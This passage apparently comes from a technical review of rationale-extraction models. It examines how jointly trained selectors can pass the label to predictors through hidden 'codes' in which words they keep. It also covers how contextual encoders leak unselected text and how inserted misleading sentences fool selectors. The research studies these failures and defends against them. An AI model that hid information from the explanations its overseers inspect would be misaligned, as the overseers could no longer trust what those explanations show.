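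This is strong evidence that the selection itself carried information. The predictor received only words from the document, and the whole document was of little use without the claim, so the additional 22 to 24 points must have come mostly from which words the selector chose. However, the selector did not necessarily encode the label itself. For the claim that Harris Jayaraj is Indian, it kept "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the document. The predictor could infer roughly what the claim was about from such a selection, and then infer the answer. In either case, information from unselected text reached the predictor through the choice of words.

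To measure the problem, Holvoet defines a model's degree of unfaithfulness as

u = accuracy of f on x_S − accuracy of f* on x_S

where f is the predictor that trained with the selector and f* is a predictor that trained separately, here BERT on full texts. If the selected words are good evidence, both predictors should be able to use them. If they carry a private code, only f can. For the best models that avoided the claim, f scored 0.82 on the validation data and f* scored 0.49, so u was 0.33.

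The table gives averages over five to seven runs, calculated from Holvoet's individual results. The last two rows use a corrective loss, explained below.

| Training | Text selected | Test accuracy | u | Share of the claim selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 2% to 90% |
| Ordinary | 20% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 4% to 94% |
| Penalty on the claim | 10% | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0% to 49% |
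| Penalty on the claim | 20% | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0% to 2% |
| Corrective loss | 10% | 0.74 | 0.10 | 59% to 90% |
| Corrective loss | 20% | 0.86 | 0.03 | 78% to 99% |

The most worrying results come from ordinary training, where nothing discouraged the model from selecting the claim. One model that kept 10% of the text selected only 2% of the claim, yet it had a test accuracy of 0.75 and a u of 0.36. Other models with the same settings but different random seeds selected most of the claim and had a u close to zero, so a developer can't assume from one good run that the next will also be good.

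The measure shares a weakness with the standard word-removal tests. Because f* was trained on full texts, unfamiliar fragments could raise u even without a code. A predictor trained on many different fragments would be a fairer reference. The test without the claim doesn't depend on f*, so it gives better evidence that codes exist.

The corrective loss penalises the squared difference between the outputs of f and f* on the selected text:

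L_u = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)²

Here y_i and ŷ_i are the two predictors' outputs for example i, and f* stays fixed. A code that only f can decode makes the outputs differ, so this loss discourages it. Adding the loss lowered u and led the selector to keep much more of the claim. Part of the fall in u is expected, because the loss trains the model on nearly the same quantity. With 10% of the text, average accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.74, though Holvoet describes accuracy as similar.

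Holvoet also looked for the code itself but could not find it. Models trained to avoid the claim tended to select nouns and numbers, often repeatedly, as in "papua indonesia guinea papua papua guinea". Holvoet also tried Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, but the attempt was inconclusive because estimating them on such long texts took too much computation.

On MultiRC, models that selected none of the question or proposed answer scored 60% and 64%, compared with 74% for full-text BERT. This evidence is weaker because Holvoet did not measure how well a classifier could do with only the passage.

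### Whether highlights and separate training prevent codes

Highlight supervision heavily penalizes crude codes. If annotators never highlight commas, keeping one with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1 raises its cross-entropy from 0.11 to 2.30. But a code can also use words on which annotators disagree. If they include "film" in half of their highlights, whatever the label, the average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the selector gives the word a probability of 0.5. Using 0.6 for positive reviews and 0.4 for negative ones raises the loss only to 0.71. After rounding at 0.5, the selector then keeps "film" in every positive review and drops it from every negative one, so the mask reveals the label perfectly.

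This calculation shows only that supervised selectors could still learn a code. Neither Jacovi and Goldberg's measurements nor Holvoet's experiments included a selector trained on human highlights, so they can't show how often supervised selectors learn a code, or how much less often they do so than unsupervised ones.

Separate training also helps. In FRESH, the predictor's loss never reaches the selector, so the selector isn't trained to produce a code for the predictor. But FRESH's predictor trains on the selector's output and can learn any accidental pattern in it. The supervised pipeline in ERASER is better protected against this, because its predictor trains only on human-highlighted text and can't learn a code from the selector.

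The pipeline's predictor can still learn to infer the label from patterns in what annotators highlighted, such as the label leakage that Carton and colleagues found in e-SNLI. A selector that closely imitated those highlights would reproduce the pattern.

Holvoet's test could help fill the gap in the evidence. A researcher could train a selector and predictor jointly with human highlights, then give the selector's selections to a second predictor trained only on human-highlighted text. A large difference in accuracy between the two predictors would suggest that the joint model had learned a code, or at least that its predictor depended on peculiarities of its selector.

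Researchers have also tried to prevent codes without using human highlights. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a third module, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and trains the selector to make it fail. A selector that kept only a comma would do badly, because the remaining words would still reveal the label. But a selector could make the third module fail by selecting the real evidence along with a coded comma, and the predictor could still rely on the comma.

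*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) removes the selector's access to the full input and builds up the selection step by step. This addresses the cause of the problem, since a selector that has not processed "Iran" can't use it to decide what else to keep. But human highlighters read the whole text first, so this restriction may make it harder for the selector to imitate them.

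### When the mask comes after the encoder

Codes let unselected text affect a label indirectly. If a model applies its mask to contextual vectors, unselected text can also reach the predictor directly. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model for European Court of Human Rights cases. The model takes the paragraphs that set out the facts of a case, predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants say a state has violated, and selects the paragraphs that support its prediction.

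BERT first encodes each paragraph separately. Two further transformer layers then mix information between paragraphs, and the model uses the resulting vectors both to select paragraphs and to predict the articles. It gives each paragraph a score a_i between zero and one, sets z_i to 1 if the score is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and combines the selected vectors:

D = maxpool(z_1 P_1, …, z_N P_N)

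Maxpool keeps the highest value in each position of the vectors. The mask is strictly hard, but each paragraph vector P_i may already contain information from the other paragraphs.

For example, one paragraph might give the applicant's year of birth and country of residence, while another reports a beating by police officers. Even if the model selects only the first, it could use information about the beating to predict an alleged violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture, because the mixing layers may have copied that information into the first paragraph's vector. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the beating played no part in the prediction. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that all their models probably leak some information in this way.

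This leak would be fairly easy to fix. BERT's original paragraph vectors contain nothing from other paragraphs, so the model could run the mixing layers twice, first on all the paragraphs to make the selection and then on only the selected ones to make the prediction. The reasons for the selection could still be hidden, but the predictor would no longer receive information directly from the rest of the case.

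Chalkidis and colleagues also compared supervision with other ways of training the mask. They had no human highlights for the 9,000 training cases, so they used "silver" rationales, the paragraphs that the judges cited in their decisions. Software identified these paragraphs from phrases such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4". Training penalizes the supervised model for the average difference between its mask and the silver one.

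Their alternative, the singularity constraint, requires the mask Z to work better than a random mask Z^r of about the same size:

L_r = (1 − cos(Z^r, Z)) × L_g(Z, Z^r)

L_g is low when the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct articles, and lower probabilities to the others, with its own mask than with the random mask. The first factor reduces the penalty when the two masks overlap. All three models in the table keep about a third of the paragraphs. F1 scores are percentages.

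| Training of the mask | F1, full case | F1, selected paragraphs | F1, other paragraphs | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on length only | 73.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 0.063 | 0.181 |
| Singularity constraint | 72.8 | 70.5 | 55.9 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| Silver rationales | 73.1 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0.053 | 0.191 |

The model trained on silver rationales was more faithful than the one with only a length limit, but less faithful than the one with the singularity constraint. The differences are small, and the singularity constraint has an advantage because it trains the model on something close to what these tests measure.

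The result is weak evidence about careful human highlights, because the silver supervision seems to have had almost no effect. On 50 cases, the supervised model and the model that had never trained on the silver rationales both scored 43.1% against them on mean R-precision, the share of a model's top-ranked paragraphs that are in the reference rationale. The model with the singularity constraint scored 45.1%. It also agreed best with a legal expert's selections, at 53.6%, compared with 51.4% for the supervised model and 35.1% for random choices. The expert noted that judges sometimes cite paragraphs for technical reasons, so the silver targets included text that did not support the allegations.

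### Sentences that mislead the selector

A selector can also choose badly without any code or leak. Chalkidis and colleagues found that their models tended to select references to medical examinations as support for Article 3, even without concrete evidence of mistreatment. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this weakness systematically by inserting misleading sentences into texts.

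For FEVER, they added an altered version of the claim to the document. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the document about Lopez. The new sentence resembles the claim but has no bearing on it, so the correct label stays the same. They made similar sentences for MultiRC and for SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. None of the models had trained on texts with such additions.

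They compared full-text BERT with a select-then-predict model of the kind Holvoet later used. Theirs selected whole sentences. They trained each model with and without human rationales. When trained with rationales, the full-text model learned to mark them as a second task, but it could still use the whole text for its prediction. For SQuAD, the rationale was the sentence containing the answer. The table gives scores before and after the attack, using accuracy for FEVER and MultiRC and F1 for SQuAD. The scores after the attack are averaged over insertions at the start and end of the text.

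| Dataset | Full text | Full text, with rationales | Mask | Mask, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 91.9 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| FEVER, drop | 12.8 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| MultiRC, drop | 7.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 87.0 → 57.3 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| SQuAD, drop | 28.1 | 29.7 | 20.6 | 30.0 |

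Without human rationales, the mask made the model less vulnerable to the attack on all three datasets. Training the mask on human rationales improved performance on unaltered text by 2.4 to 9.4 points, but the masked models with and without rationales scored almost the same on the altered texts.

The supervised selector selected the inserted sentence more often than the unsupervised one did. On MultiRC, the rates were 58.7% with supervision and 35.8% without. On FEVER, with the sentence at the start of the document, they were about 88% and 56%. The supervised selector also selected the real evidence more often, in 88% of the FEVER examples compared with 66% without supervision. It had probably learned from human rationales that evidence tends to resemble the claim, and the attack exploits that resemblance.

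On FEVER, the model was 92.4% accurate when the supervised selector kept the evidence and left out the inserted sentence, 85.5% when it kept both, and 74.1% when it kept only the inserted sentence. The mask therefore protects the predictor only if the selector rejects the misleading text.

A mask can even make an attack more effective. Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews rated for cleanliness, which reduced the accuracy of the unsupervised masked model by 34.8 points, compared with 20.2 for full-text BERT. The selector kept the added adjective 98.5% of the time. One misleading adjective makes up a larger share of a short selection than of the full review, which may explain why the masked model lost more accuracy. On beer reviews, the selector kept the added adjective only 20.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 5.8 points with the mask, compared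 with 34.3 without it.

During these attacks, the predictor still receives only the text that the selector keeps. If the selector rejects "Jason Bourne was unmarried", the predictor never receives it. If the selector keeps it, a user who reads the selected text can see that the sentence is irrelevant and distrust the label. But even a rejected sentence can do harm, because it may change which other sentences the selector keeps.

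Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for keeping them. On FEVER, the supervised model's drop in accuracy fell from 8.8 to 3.9 points, and it selected the misleading sentence in about 30% of examples instead of 88%. Without human rationales, the same training reduced the rate of selecting the misleading sentence to about 9%. On MultiRC, the supervised model's drop in accuracy fell only from 5.0 to 4.6 points.
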